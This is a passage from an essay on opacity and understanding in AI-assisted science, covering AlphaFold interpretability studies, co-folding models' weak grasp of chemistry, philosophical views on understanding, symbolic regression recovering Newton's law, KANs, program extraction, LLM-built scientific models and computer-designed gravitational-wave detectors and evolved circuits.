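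To test this, they withheld the alignment and gave AlphaFold a sequence together with a decoy, a candidate shape that might be right or wrong. They also blanked out the decoy's own sequence, because AlphaFold was overconfident about decoys whose sequence matched the target. They scored each decoy by multiplying together two of AlphaFold's confidence measures and the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output. Across 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, the rank correlation between this score and the decoy's true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.760 for the hand-written energy function in Rosetta, a standard modelling program. AlphaFold also beat every competing method at ranking decoys for the CASP14 proteins, which it had not trained on. Yet its own predictions for the 133 proteins were poor without alignments or decoys, so it could identify good shapes that it could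 not find itself.

Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function whose optimum lies near the protein's true shape. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025), a study of a protein that binds many partners, concludes that AlphaFold's learned function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima. Even if AlphaFold does contain an energy function, scientists can't interpret it. Rosetta's function ranks decoys less accurately, but scientists can interpret its terms because people designed them.

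More recently, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026, *Two Stages of Folding*) intervened inside OpenFold, a public reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, and two similar models, ESMFold and Boltz-1. They copied internal numbers from a protein containing a hairpin, where the chain doubles back on itself, into a protein that normally forms a spiral there. They also did the reverse. When they replaced the numbers in every block, about 40% of some 10,000 attempts produced the donor's shape. They then replaced the numbers in one block at a time. In ESMFold and OpenFold, copying the numbers for single residues worked in early blocks, and copying those for pairs of residues worked in later ones. The early blocks seem to pass chemical information such as charge into the pair table, which the later blocks turn into something close to a map of distances.

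The researchers also found a direction in the internal numbers that separates positive residues from negative ones. When they shifted the numbers for two neighbouring spirals towards opposite charges, without changing the sequence, all three models predicted hairpins. Shifting both strands of an existing ESMFold hairpin towards the same charge moved the strands about 10 ångströms further apart. This is good evidence that the models use charge in roughly the way a chemist would expect, at least for the structures tested. But some of the altered predictions had colliding atoms or broken chains, and the experiments don't show that real proteins would fold that way.

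In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) attempted a wider inventory of ESMFold's internal features. They used sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. A language model named 8,567 of these features, and the researchers traced which ones influenced which. Known biochemistry supported about 73% of the links. One supported link runs from a feature for the amino acid leucine to a feature for contacts between distant parts of the chain, which makes sense because leucine tends to sit in the protein's interior. A rejected link runs from glycine and histidine to a kind of bond that only cysteine can form.

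Biochemical reasons are easy to think of for many pairs of labels, so I put more weight on the causal test. Switching off a feature changed its linked partner 1.42 times as much as a matched control did, a real but modest effect. The unsupported links could be mistakes by ESMFold, wrong labels or unfamiliar biochemistry, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

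AlphaFold 3 and its rivals predict the structure of a protein together with other molecules, such as a drug. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether the predictions of four of these models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) reflect chemistry. One test used CDK2, a human protein that binds the negatively charged molecule ATP, partly through positively charged residues. The researchers altered the 11 residues in contact with ATP and compared the models' predictions with physics simulations of the same altered proteins.

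| Change to the 11 residues | Probability that ATP is bound, by simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place ATP correctly |
| Replaced with glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All keep ATP in the site |
| Replaced with bulky phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep ATP fully in the site, and two move it but stay biased towards the site |
| Replaced with residues of contrasting size and polarity | 0% | All keep ATP in the site |

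The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, since the simulation also found ATP bound 42% of the time. The other two changes provide much stronger evidence. Some predicted structures had ATP atoms overlapping the protein's atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but three of the four models behaved the same way on a protein and drug that were not in it.

Masters and colleagues then made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each kind of change, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. The confidence score was little help in identifying these cases. Among complexes scoring above 80, between 42% and 52% had the molecule in its original position after the changes, compared with 78% without them.

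The researchers attribute this to the search for related proteins, which a few mutations barely affect, so the models receive almost the same alignment and templates as before. The altered protein still looks like a member of a family that binds ATP. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) likewise finds that these models' accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to their training data.

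Still, the models had learned some chemistry. When Masters and colleagues gave the molecule itself more and more positive charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved it partly out of the site. Boltz-1 is also one of the models in which Lu and colleagues produced hairpins by changing internal charges. It seems to use charge when it folds a chain, yet it often fails to apply the same chemistry to a molecule in a familiar pocket. A chemist who had seen only its successes would not have predicted this inconsistency without running the model, and de Regt's criterion of intelligibility requires that kind of prediction.

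As with the asthma rule, ordinary test cases don't reveal the problem. Researchers can't tell from natural proteins whether a model calculates forces or recognises protein families, because both kinds of model put ATP in the same place.

### Whether scientists need to understand it

Some philosophers think opacity matters less to science than it seems. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. Her example of a transparent model is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, in which people move house if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own type, and segregation results. The rules are easy to understand, but until researchers had evidence that such preferences drive real moves, the model explained only how segregation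 could happen.

Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* also compares two image classifiers that are about equally opaque. One detects skin cancer, and doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to the disease. The other is meant to detect sexual orientation from faces, but scientists dispute whether the two are related. Sullivan concludes that the first can provide more understanding.

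By this standard AlphaFold does well on what shape a natural protein has, because blind tests connect its outputs to experiments. It does much worse on why the protein takes that shape, because there is little evidence that its internal steps correspond to physical ones. Sullivan's later paper accepts that there is also an internal problem, since scientists must check that any dependence they extract from a model is really how the model works. I think AlphaFold 3 shows how closely the two problems are connected, because scientists can't gather evidence that a model's internal steps match physical ones until they have some idea what those steps are.

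*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes between using a network to suggest a hypothesis and treating its output as a finding. In one of its cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so they looked for a connection between the properties and eventually proved a theorem. The network's opacity is harmless here because the proof doesn't depend on the network. But Duede argues that when the output is the finding, opacity makes it harder to justify, and he gives protein folding as an example.

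Biologists use AlphaFold both to propose candidates for testing and as a source of findings. Drug researchers have searched for new binding molecules with AlphaFold 2 models and with experimental structures, and *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) notes that the two approaches found similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality. In these searches AlphaFold only proposes candidates, which later tests can reject. A biologist who looks up the predicted shape of a protein with no experimental data is treating the prediction as a finding. Duede thinks a good record on test data usually isn't enough to justify that. His standard seems too strict for ordinary proteins, whose shapes AlphaFold has predicted in blind tests with errors smaller than an atom.

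The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this kind of trust under the name computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes it as the view that scientists may believe a method's results if the method yields trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of a network that searched the Hubble telescope's archive for asteroid trails. It found 2,487 new candidates, and scientists who examined them confirmed 1,701.

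It is hard to say over what range a method is reliable. Doboszewski and Elder require varied training data, a continuing record of possible biases, and tests on the kinds of cases scientists already know. Beyond those cases, they also want agreement with independent methods. AlphaFold 2 meets the testing requirement for natural proteins. For altered binding sites, which fall outside the known cases, AlphaFold 3's predictions often disagreed with physics simulation, the independent method. Reliabilism can therefore justify trust in AlphaFold for the uses people have tested, but they can't use it to predict which new uses will fail.

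The philosopher Emanuele Ratti asks whether scientists keep epistemic control when they use such tools. With AlphaFold they keep some, because they choose the protein, can improve the alignment, and can ignore low-confidence regions or run an experiment. But they can't correct a particular piece of the model's reasoning, as doctors could with the pneumonia model by setting its asthma term to zero. Adjusting the charges represented inside a model is a crude first step toward that kind of correction.

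### Opacity without learning

Doboszewski and Elder's main example of harmful opacity is a set of simulations that people wrote from known physics, without machine learning. The simulations model hot magnetised plasma under strong gravity, and astronomers use them to interpret images of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The Event Horizon Telescope team compared them with 11 facts drawn from observation, such as the source's size and how much its brightness varies, and no simulation matched all 11. Two of the standard simulations matched all nine facts that didn't concern variability. Six less conventional ones passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran them for longer.

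The astronomers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong, or the numerical approximations distort the result. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because scientists can't trace their successes and failures to particular assumptions. Complexity was enough to make these simulations opaque, which weakens the idea that opacity comes from machine learning alone.

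The astronomers, though, know which equations they put in and can change one assumption at a time, even if the results are hard to interpret. AlphaFold's users have no list of assumptions for the learned part. So learning may still add a kind of opacity that hand-built simulations mostly avoid.

### No understandable rival

Biologists still have no understandable model that predicts protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold. Research in 2025 and 2026 explained parts of opaque networks without replacing them, and in October 2026 Liu and colleagues still described folding models as black boxes. Lu and colleagues mention SimpleFold, a simpler design without the pair table, but it is also a neural network. Understandable alternatives based on physics are much less accurate. When researchers specify the binding site, a standard physics-based program places about 60% of molecules correctly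 on a common benchmark, compared with more than 93% for AlphaFold 3. The gap may be narrower for molecules unlike those in AlphaFold 3's training data.

This is evidence that the opacity is inherent, and it is stronger than it would be if scientists had shown little interest in the problem. They worked on it for more than 50 years, and many of them tried to solve it with explicit physics. It isn't proof, though, because an understandable model might exist but require too much computation to run. Jumper and colleagues attribute the difficulties of the physical approach partly to the amount of computation needed to simulate molecules.

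## Planetary orbits: turning a trained network into an equation

Scientists have no short formula for how a protein folds, but they have had one for how planets move since 1687. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

*F* = *G* × *M*₁ × *M*₂ / *r*²

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the bodies' masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used this law to test a two-step method. They trained a neural network to predict the motions of the solar system without giving it the law or the masses, and then searched for an equation to replace the network.

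### A network with a place for forces

The data came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that lists the positions of bodies in the solar system. The researchers took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

They used a graph network, a type of neural network that represents objects as points and the relations between them as links. Each body was a point, and each of the 465 pairs of bodies had a link. A small network called the edge function took in the displacement between two bodies, together with one adjustable number for each body, and output three numbers, one for each direction in space. To predict a body's acceleration, the model added up the outputs for all 30 of its links and divided the total by the body's own number:

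acceleration = sum of edge outputs / body's number

Newton's second law has the same form: acceleration equals force divided by mass. If training went well, the edge outputs should therefore behave like forces and the adjustable numbers like masses. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had already described this correspondence. Lemos and colleagues made the two outputs for each pair equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. Gradient descent adjusted the edge function's weights and the masses together, with the Sun's mass fixed at 1.

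Lemos and colleagues knew where in their network to look for the force because of how they had structured it, whereas AlphaFold's engineers could not tell what the entries in its pair table stood for. A network without such a structure can predict orbits well and still contain nothing like Newton's law. Other researchers trained a transformer that predicted planetary paths accurately, but the forces they extracted from it did not match the real ones.

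On the test years, the graph network's squared relative error in acceleration averaged about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5%. Its predicted orbits followed the real ones at first but drifted away after several months. Simulating six months takes nearly 9,000 half-hour steps, and errors carry over from each step to the next.

The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. The errors tended to be largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moons. The Sun's pull on Venus is proportional to Venus's mass, but dividing by that mass to get the acceleration cancels it out. Venus would follow almost the same orbit if it were twice as heavy, so its mass can be inferred only from its slight pull on other bodies.

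### How symbolic regression works

The second step was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits data, whereas ordinary regression only finds the coefficients of a given formula. Lemos and colleagues collected 500 new examples of the edge function's inputs and outputs and searched for a formula that reproduced the outputs. Because they had trained the network first, they only needed a formula for a single force. Searching for one that fitted the orbits of all 31 interacting bodies directly would have taken orders of magnitude longer, because gradient descent can't move from one formula to another.

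A formula could contain constants, the two masses, the three coordinates of the displacement, the distance, and the operations of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. That makes 11 kinds of symbol, so there are 11¹³, or about 35 trillion, strings of 13 symbols. Most are meaningless, but the rest are still far too many to try one by one.

PySR, the program the researchers used, applies genetic programming to formulas. It might change a plus sign to a multiplication sign or swap parts between two formulas that have done well, and it also tunes their constants. This kind of search often produces long results, so PySR scores each candidate against the next shorter one:

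score = improvement in accuracy / number of added symbols

Suppose the edge function outputs forces of 16, 3.9 and 1.1 at distances of 1, 2 and 4 (invented figures). Every number, variable and operation counts as one symbol, so 14/*r* has three symbols and 16/(*r* × *r*) has five. The error is the average squared difference between the formula and the three outputs. The differences for 14/*r* are −2, 3.1 and 2.4, which give an error of (4 + 9.61 + 5.76)/3 = 6.46. The differences for 16/(*r* × *r*) are 0, 0.1 and −0.1, which give an error of 0.00667.

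In this example, the improvement is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the error falls. The score of 16/(*r* × *r*) is then ln(6.46/0.00667)/2, or 3.44. The table also includes a shorter and a longer candidate.

| Formula | Symbols | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 41.8 | none |
| 14 / *r* | 3 | 6.46 | 0.93 |
| 16 / (*r* × *r*) | 5 | 0.00667 | 3.44 |
| 16 / (*r* × *r*) + 0.01 × *r* | 9 | 0.00603 | 0.025 |

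The longest formula fits best, but its four extra symbols improve the fit only slightly, and it may just be reproducing an error in the network's outputs.

The real search tested more than a hundred million candidates. The one with the highest score gave the force along one axis as

*F*ₓ = −*G* × *M*₁ × *M*₂ × *x* / (*r* × *r* × *r*)

where *x* is the displacement along that axis. Since *x*/*r* only sets the direction, the size of the force falls with the square of the distance, as Newton's law requires. This formula has 13 symbols. The best longer candidate had 17 and predicted the same orbits.

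The equation predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from, probably because such a short formula cannot reproduce the network's irregular errors. The researchers then replaced the edge function with the equation and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

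So the readable model was no less accurate here. It is also intelligible by de Regt's criterion, because anyone who knows the equation can see that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, even for bodies nobody has observed. The edge function had more than 10,000 weights, and Lemos and colleagues expected it to be accurate only on inputs like those it was trained on.

### Rediscovering a law and finding a new one

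Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover the law only because they built in prior knowledge, especially Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that no direction in space is special. They also put distances and forces on logarithmic scales, which made learning easier, and gave the search the distance *r* as an input, which was another large hint. Calculating a distance from three coordinates requires a square root, which was not among the allowed operations, so the search could not have produced Newton's law exactly without that input.

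The data were also easier to work with than the phrase "real observations" suggests. NASA calculates the half-hourly positions of the 31 bodies using a physical model that already includes gravity and is fitted to measurements from telescopes, radar and spacecraft. The experiment shows that the method can recover a law from data that follow it closely, but not that it can do so from raw measurements.

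An unknown law might be much harder to notice. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts, which Einstein explained with general relativity. His correction to Mercury's acceleration is about one part in ten million, while the network's typical error was 4.5%. A search that treats small mismatches as noise and favors short formulas would return Newton's law without the correction.

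Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish between verifying that a model has learned a concept scientists already suspect and discovering one they don't have. Verifying is usually easier. They also describe a case of discovery, in which physicists applied the same two-step method to a simulation of dark matter and got a new formula that estimates how concentrated dark matter is in one place from the masses of nearby structures. Physicists can read this formula, but there was no existing theory for it to confirm, as there was with Newton's law, so they still have to work out why it holds.

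### Networks made of curves

Symbolic regression replaces part of a network with an equation after training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed making the network itself easier to read. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, each connection has a curve learned in training instead of a single weight, and the neurons only add. The additive model for pneumonia is roughly a KAN with one layer, but a KAN can have several.

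Stacking allows a KAN to represent quantities that multiply each other. For example, Newton's law is equivalent to

*F* = exp(log *G* + log *M*₁ + log *M*₂ − 2 log *r*)

A KAN could represent this with three curves in the first layer, one for each mass and one for the distance. A neuron would add their values, and a fourth curve would apply the exponential and multiply by *G*. A physicist who recognised the four curves could write down the law. The mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that sums and one-variable functions are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. Their theorem does not guarantee smooth curves, though, and some functions may need curves too jagged to learn or read.

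Liu and colleagues found that small KANs could match or beat larger ordinary networks at fitting functions, and used them to help rediscover laws in mathematics and physics. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), a later version added neurons that multiply and a tool that converts the curves into formulas, which lets researchers search for conservation laws. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) applied a KAN with only 25 curves to the quantum physics problem of finding the energies that separate states where particles stay in place from states where they spread out.

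Larger KANs are less promising. *seqKAN* (2025) points out that a curve has more adjustable numbers than a single weight, so a KAN is a practical alternative only if it needs far fewer connections. Alves (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, put KAN layers into a language model with about 10 million parameters and reconstructed all 884,736 of their curves, which would take more than ten days of continuous viewing at one second each. About 88% of the curves were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4% were inactive.

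Even then, the reader would not understand the model. A doctor can interpret the age curve in the pneumonia model because she knows what age is, but a curve deep inside a KAN takes as its input a sum of other curves, and that sum may have no name. The KANs that Alves tested also did not consistently outperform strong ordinary networks on language benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, notes that KANs still take more resources to train and that nobody has convincingly shown them to work at the scale of large language models.

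### Extracting code from small networks

For some tasks, the short solution is a procedure rather than a single equation. To add two binary numbers, for instance, people work through the digits and carry a 1 when necessary. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on 62 tasks of this kind and built MIPS, a system designed to turn each network into a Python program automatically.

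MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few internal numbers as memory. For each task, MIPS looks for a very small network that makes no mistakes on the test data. It then checks whether the memory takes only certain separate values. Suppose one number in memory is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. Each of these equals 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them as 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the memory consists of whole numbers or bits, MIPS can tabulate how the memory changes at each step and use symbolic regression to find rules that reproduce the table.

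In the network for binary addition, the memory formed four tight clusters, which MIPS read as two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program was a ripple-carry adder, a standard method of addition. The researchers used separate software to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, which testing could not have proved for the original network.

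Another task was to output the sum of the last five numbers in a list. An ordinary programmer would store the five numbers and add them. Without MIPS's full set of simplifying steps, the extracted program had five variables that started at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and it updated them with rules such as

new *d* = −*b* + *e* − *x* + 472

where *x* is the latest number in the list. The output was 483 − *d*. This program gives correct sums, but nobody would guess its purpose at a glance. After the simplifying steps, the program from the same kind of network simply stored the last five numbers and added them up.

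The two programs do the same job, so the task isn't what makes one so much harder to read. Michaud and colleagues trace the difficulty to random starting weights. A network can store five numbers as five mixtures of them, as long as later weights undo the mixing, and there are many more mixed arrangements than tidy ones. This supports the idea that search tends to produce solutions that are hard to understand. But it also shows that such a solution can be equivalent to a tidy one, and that software can sometimes recover the tidy version.

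MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. The researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to write programs from examples, and it solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS failed when a network's memory was too noisy to separate into exact values, or when the network used continuous quantities. The researchers had also left out any task their networks could not learn perfectly. The largest memory in the study had only 81 numbers, and the researchers left transformers and much larger networks to future work. Since then, many researchers who want readable programs have asked language models to write them directly.

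### Scientific models written by AI

A language model can propose a scientific model as code, run it, compare the results with measurements and revise it. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), an account by the researchers Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, divides this kind of work into constraining models, building them and interpreting them. The three had already developed a method for the building step with other colleagues. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, treat the choice of a program as a question of probability:

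*P*(program given data) ∝ *P*(data given program) × *P*(program)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the probability that the language model would write that program without information about how well it fits. Suppose the language model is nine times as likely to write program A as program B, but the measurements are 30 times as probable under B. Then B is 30/9, or about 3.3, times as probable as A overall.

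Their system, ModelSMC, keeps a population of programs. In each round it discards some that fit badly, leaves some unchanged, and passes the rest to the language model, which revises them using their history and feedback on their performance. It then estimates how probable the measurements are under each new program, averaged over the plausible values of the program's parameters. This average is low for a program that fits only at very finely tuned parameter values. On data from neuroscience and pharmacology, the method produced programs with readable mechanisms whose simulated results agreed better with the measurements.

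The learning system remains opaque. A language model writes the programs, and a second pretrained network helps estimate how well they fit. But a pharmacologist can check a finished program against what she knows about the body and test it on new patients without understanding the system that produced it. Mathematicians could likewise check the knot theorem without understanding the network behind it.

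Other systems automate more of a scientist's job. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines programs proposed by a language model with a procedure for choosing experiments. For example, if two programs fit all the existing data on a drug but make different predictions for a higher dose, trying that dose will help decide between them. *Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics* (Druga, 2026) describes AutoSim, in which coding agents write and revise whole simulation programs. AutoSim had the lowest median error of the learned methods on 9 of 20 physical datasets. A close examination of three of its programs identified the physical terms and numerical methods they used.

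AutoSim did not come first on the other 11 datasets, so a scientist who chose it for readability would sometimes lose accuracy. Writing the code can also be difficult, even when the physics is known. *WorldSolver* (2026) asked coding agents to write working simulations from descriptions of physical phenomena, and found this challenging even for frontier agents.

Language models also make rediscovery weaker evidence. The graph network of Lemos and colleagues was not trained on physics books, whereas a language model that derives Newton's law from orbits may simply be reproducing it from its training data. For an unfamiliar phenomenon, that training data can restrict the search. Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ModelSMC approaches the right probabilities as the population grows, but only if the language model has some chance of writing every program that could be correct.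 More data will not help if the model has no chance of writing the right program.

### Phenomena without a short law

All these methods work only if there is a short description to find, and most mathematical functions have none. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes or no to each combination. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one of these functions in about 17 million has a program that short. The functions found in nature are not a random sample, and physics has turned out to contain many short laws. But the success of physics may not carry over to brains or cells, because evolution did not select for short descriptions.

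The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky describes this worry in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026). Early in his career he could follow signals through the retina, or through the brain areas that control a zebra finch's song, as a series of simple steps. The cortex has been much harder to follow this way, and he suggests that neuroscientists may need new approaches and perhaps a new concept of understanding. Another essay in The Transmitter warns that AI tools may give neuroscientists "prediction without compression", leaving them with a model of the brain that they understand no better than the brain itself.

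If a phenomenon has no short law, an AI system can still write a long program to model it. ModelSMC's programs can run to hundreds of lines. Each line may be clear, but the program's overall behavior may be as hard to predict as a climate model's, especially if agents keep adding local fixes to fit each new dataset. The 13 scientists whom Druga interviewed wanted to check such programs for physical plausibility, track changes between versions and test them on independent data. These checks could show that a program is reliable without explaining why it works. Physicists also face this problem with AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors, even though they can name every part.

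## Gravitational-wave detectors: designs that can be read but not understood

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space, produced, for example, when two black holes collide. The LIGO detectors in the United States pick up these waves with laser light. A partly reflecting mirror called a beam splitter divides the light between two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long, and mirrors send it back to the splitter. A passing wave makes one arm slightly longer and the other slightly shorter, which changes how the returning beams combine.

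People have explored only about ten fundamentally different detector layouts in 60 years, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) had a computer search for others. The search used no neural network or training data, and its results are lists of lasers, mirrors and distances, so hidden network weights can't be the reason a physicist might find a design puzzling.

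### How the search worked

Ten beam splitters and mirrors can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, too many to test one by one. Gradient methods are much faster, but they need quantities that change smoothly, and a mirror is either in the layout or not. Krenn and colleagues solved this with a universal layout, a square grid of cells in which four mirrors surround a beam splitter or, in some cells, a device that routes light differently depending on its direction. Light enters from three sides of the grid, and a detector measures what comes out of the fourth.

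The program can gradually make any mirror more transparent, and a fully transparent mirror has the same effect as no mirror. It can therefore move smoothly from one layout to another by changing transparencies, distances and laser powers. The search for Newton's law could not move smoothly between formulas in this way. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463. One setting of these numbers reproduces Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors.

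A physics simulator calculated how well each setting would detect waves in a chosen band of frequencies. The loss was roughly

loss = −(sum of log sensitivity over the band) + *α* × damage penalty + *β* × bleaching penalty

Sensitivity here means the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The first penalty applies when too much laser power passes through a mirror or beam splitter, the second when too much reaches the light detector, and *α* and *β* weight the two penalties. The simulator checked 100 frequencies in each band. When the researchers used fewer, the search returned useless designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies it checked. Unlike the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, this fault is easy to expose, because anyone can simulate the frequencies in between.

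The search program, Urania, started from thousands of settings and improved 1,000 of them at a time using a form of gradient descent. It returned to the better designs more often and added small random changes to avoid getting stuck. Meanwhile, another part of the program removed components that had no effect on sensitivity. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor, mostly because the simulator is slow. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) explores replacing the simulator with a neural network. That would put an opaque model inside the search, but physicists could still check each finished design with the original simulator.

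### How much better the designs are

A new layout could beat Voyager just because its mirrors and lasers are better tuned. To rule this out, Krenn and colleagues first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency band. They report that 50 designs beat this baseline, although their breakdown adds up to 59.

| Target | Band (Hz) | Designs | Largest gain over optimised Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
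|---|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

Average gains across a band are smaller. For supernovae the best design averages 1.6 times the sensitivity of the optimised Voyager, and for neutron-star mergers 4.1 times. Even so, a detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect mergers 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it covers about 69 times the volume and should register that many times more mergers.

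These figures come from simulations that leave out thermal noise, the random jitter of the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers calculated this noise for three simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities (pairs of mirrors that light bounces between). They reduced it by raising the shortest allowed distance from 10 cm to 5 metres, but the general-purpose design still needs better coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies.

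### Three designs that physicists explained

Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in the paper that presents them. They removed parts that hardly mattered, replaced groups of mirrors with single mirrors that did the same job, and then worked out what the remaining parts were for. The German magazine Spektrum therefore went too far in saying that nobody grasps why the AI's solution works.

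In the general-purpose design, two 36-watt lasers shine into the arms from the far ends, whereas Voyager has one 152-watt laser in front of the central beam splitter. The two lasers are exactly out of step, so their light has opposite signs at the two outputs of the central beam splitter, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror closes one output, which makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up at the other. Most of the designs the researchers examined also illuminate the arms from the side, an arrangement that turned out to resemble a scheme the physicist Ronald Drever had proposed decades earlier.

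The supernova design sends the light into a ring that contains a 17-metre cavity with mirrors weighing only 10 grams. Light pushes these mirrors, and their movement changes the light. To measure this effect, the researchers gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulation, so that light could not move it. The comparison showed that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew this effect, called an optical spring, from LIGO's standard layout, but had not used it in this arrangement.

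Krenn and colleagues call the third design, for neutron-star mergers, the least intuitive of the three. They simplified it enough to explain, but the simpler version has half the sensitivity of the original. It is still based on a layout that people had not thought of.

Dozens of other designs have gone through only the automatic simplification. Micah Hanks, editor of the news site The Debrief, describes many of their tricks as baffling for now. A physicist can see that the central beam splitter in the general-purpose design lets 4.8% of the light through, but she can't tell from that number why the detector works. Light that leaves one mirror can return to it by several routes, so the mirror's effect depends on the rest of the layout. In Creel's terms, the physicists start with structural transparency but have to work for functional transparency.

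### A circuit that used its chip's physics

Search produced a stranger result at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing the cycles. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of a reconfigurable chip and provided no clock. The chip's cells react within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer, and many people thought the task was impossible.

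A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining and mutating the strings that scored well. After two or three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

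Thompson then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of those had no chain of connections to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when they were fixed. Fixing one cell whose output went nowhere made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked perfectly only over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. Another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

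Engineers who later studied the circuit could explain much of it. They found that the unconnected cells lay next to the paths of certain signals and fine-tuned the delays of those signals. They also showed that the circuit resets itself in every cycle of the input, so it is unlikely to fail after a long run. But they never found out how it measures time. Nothing in it seemed to be active during a pulse, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the output depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. Their best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge.

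### What search is responsible for

The detectors and the circuit contain nothing learned from data, but both puzzled experts. This supports the argument that search produces opaque results whatever people are searching for. Thompson's explanation is that engineers can't solve the equations for every interaction in a chip, so they divide a design into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at each level. A search that scores only performance doesn't enforce these restrictions, so it will usually return a design that breaks them.

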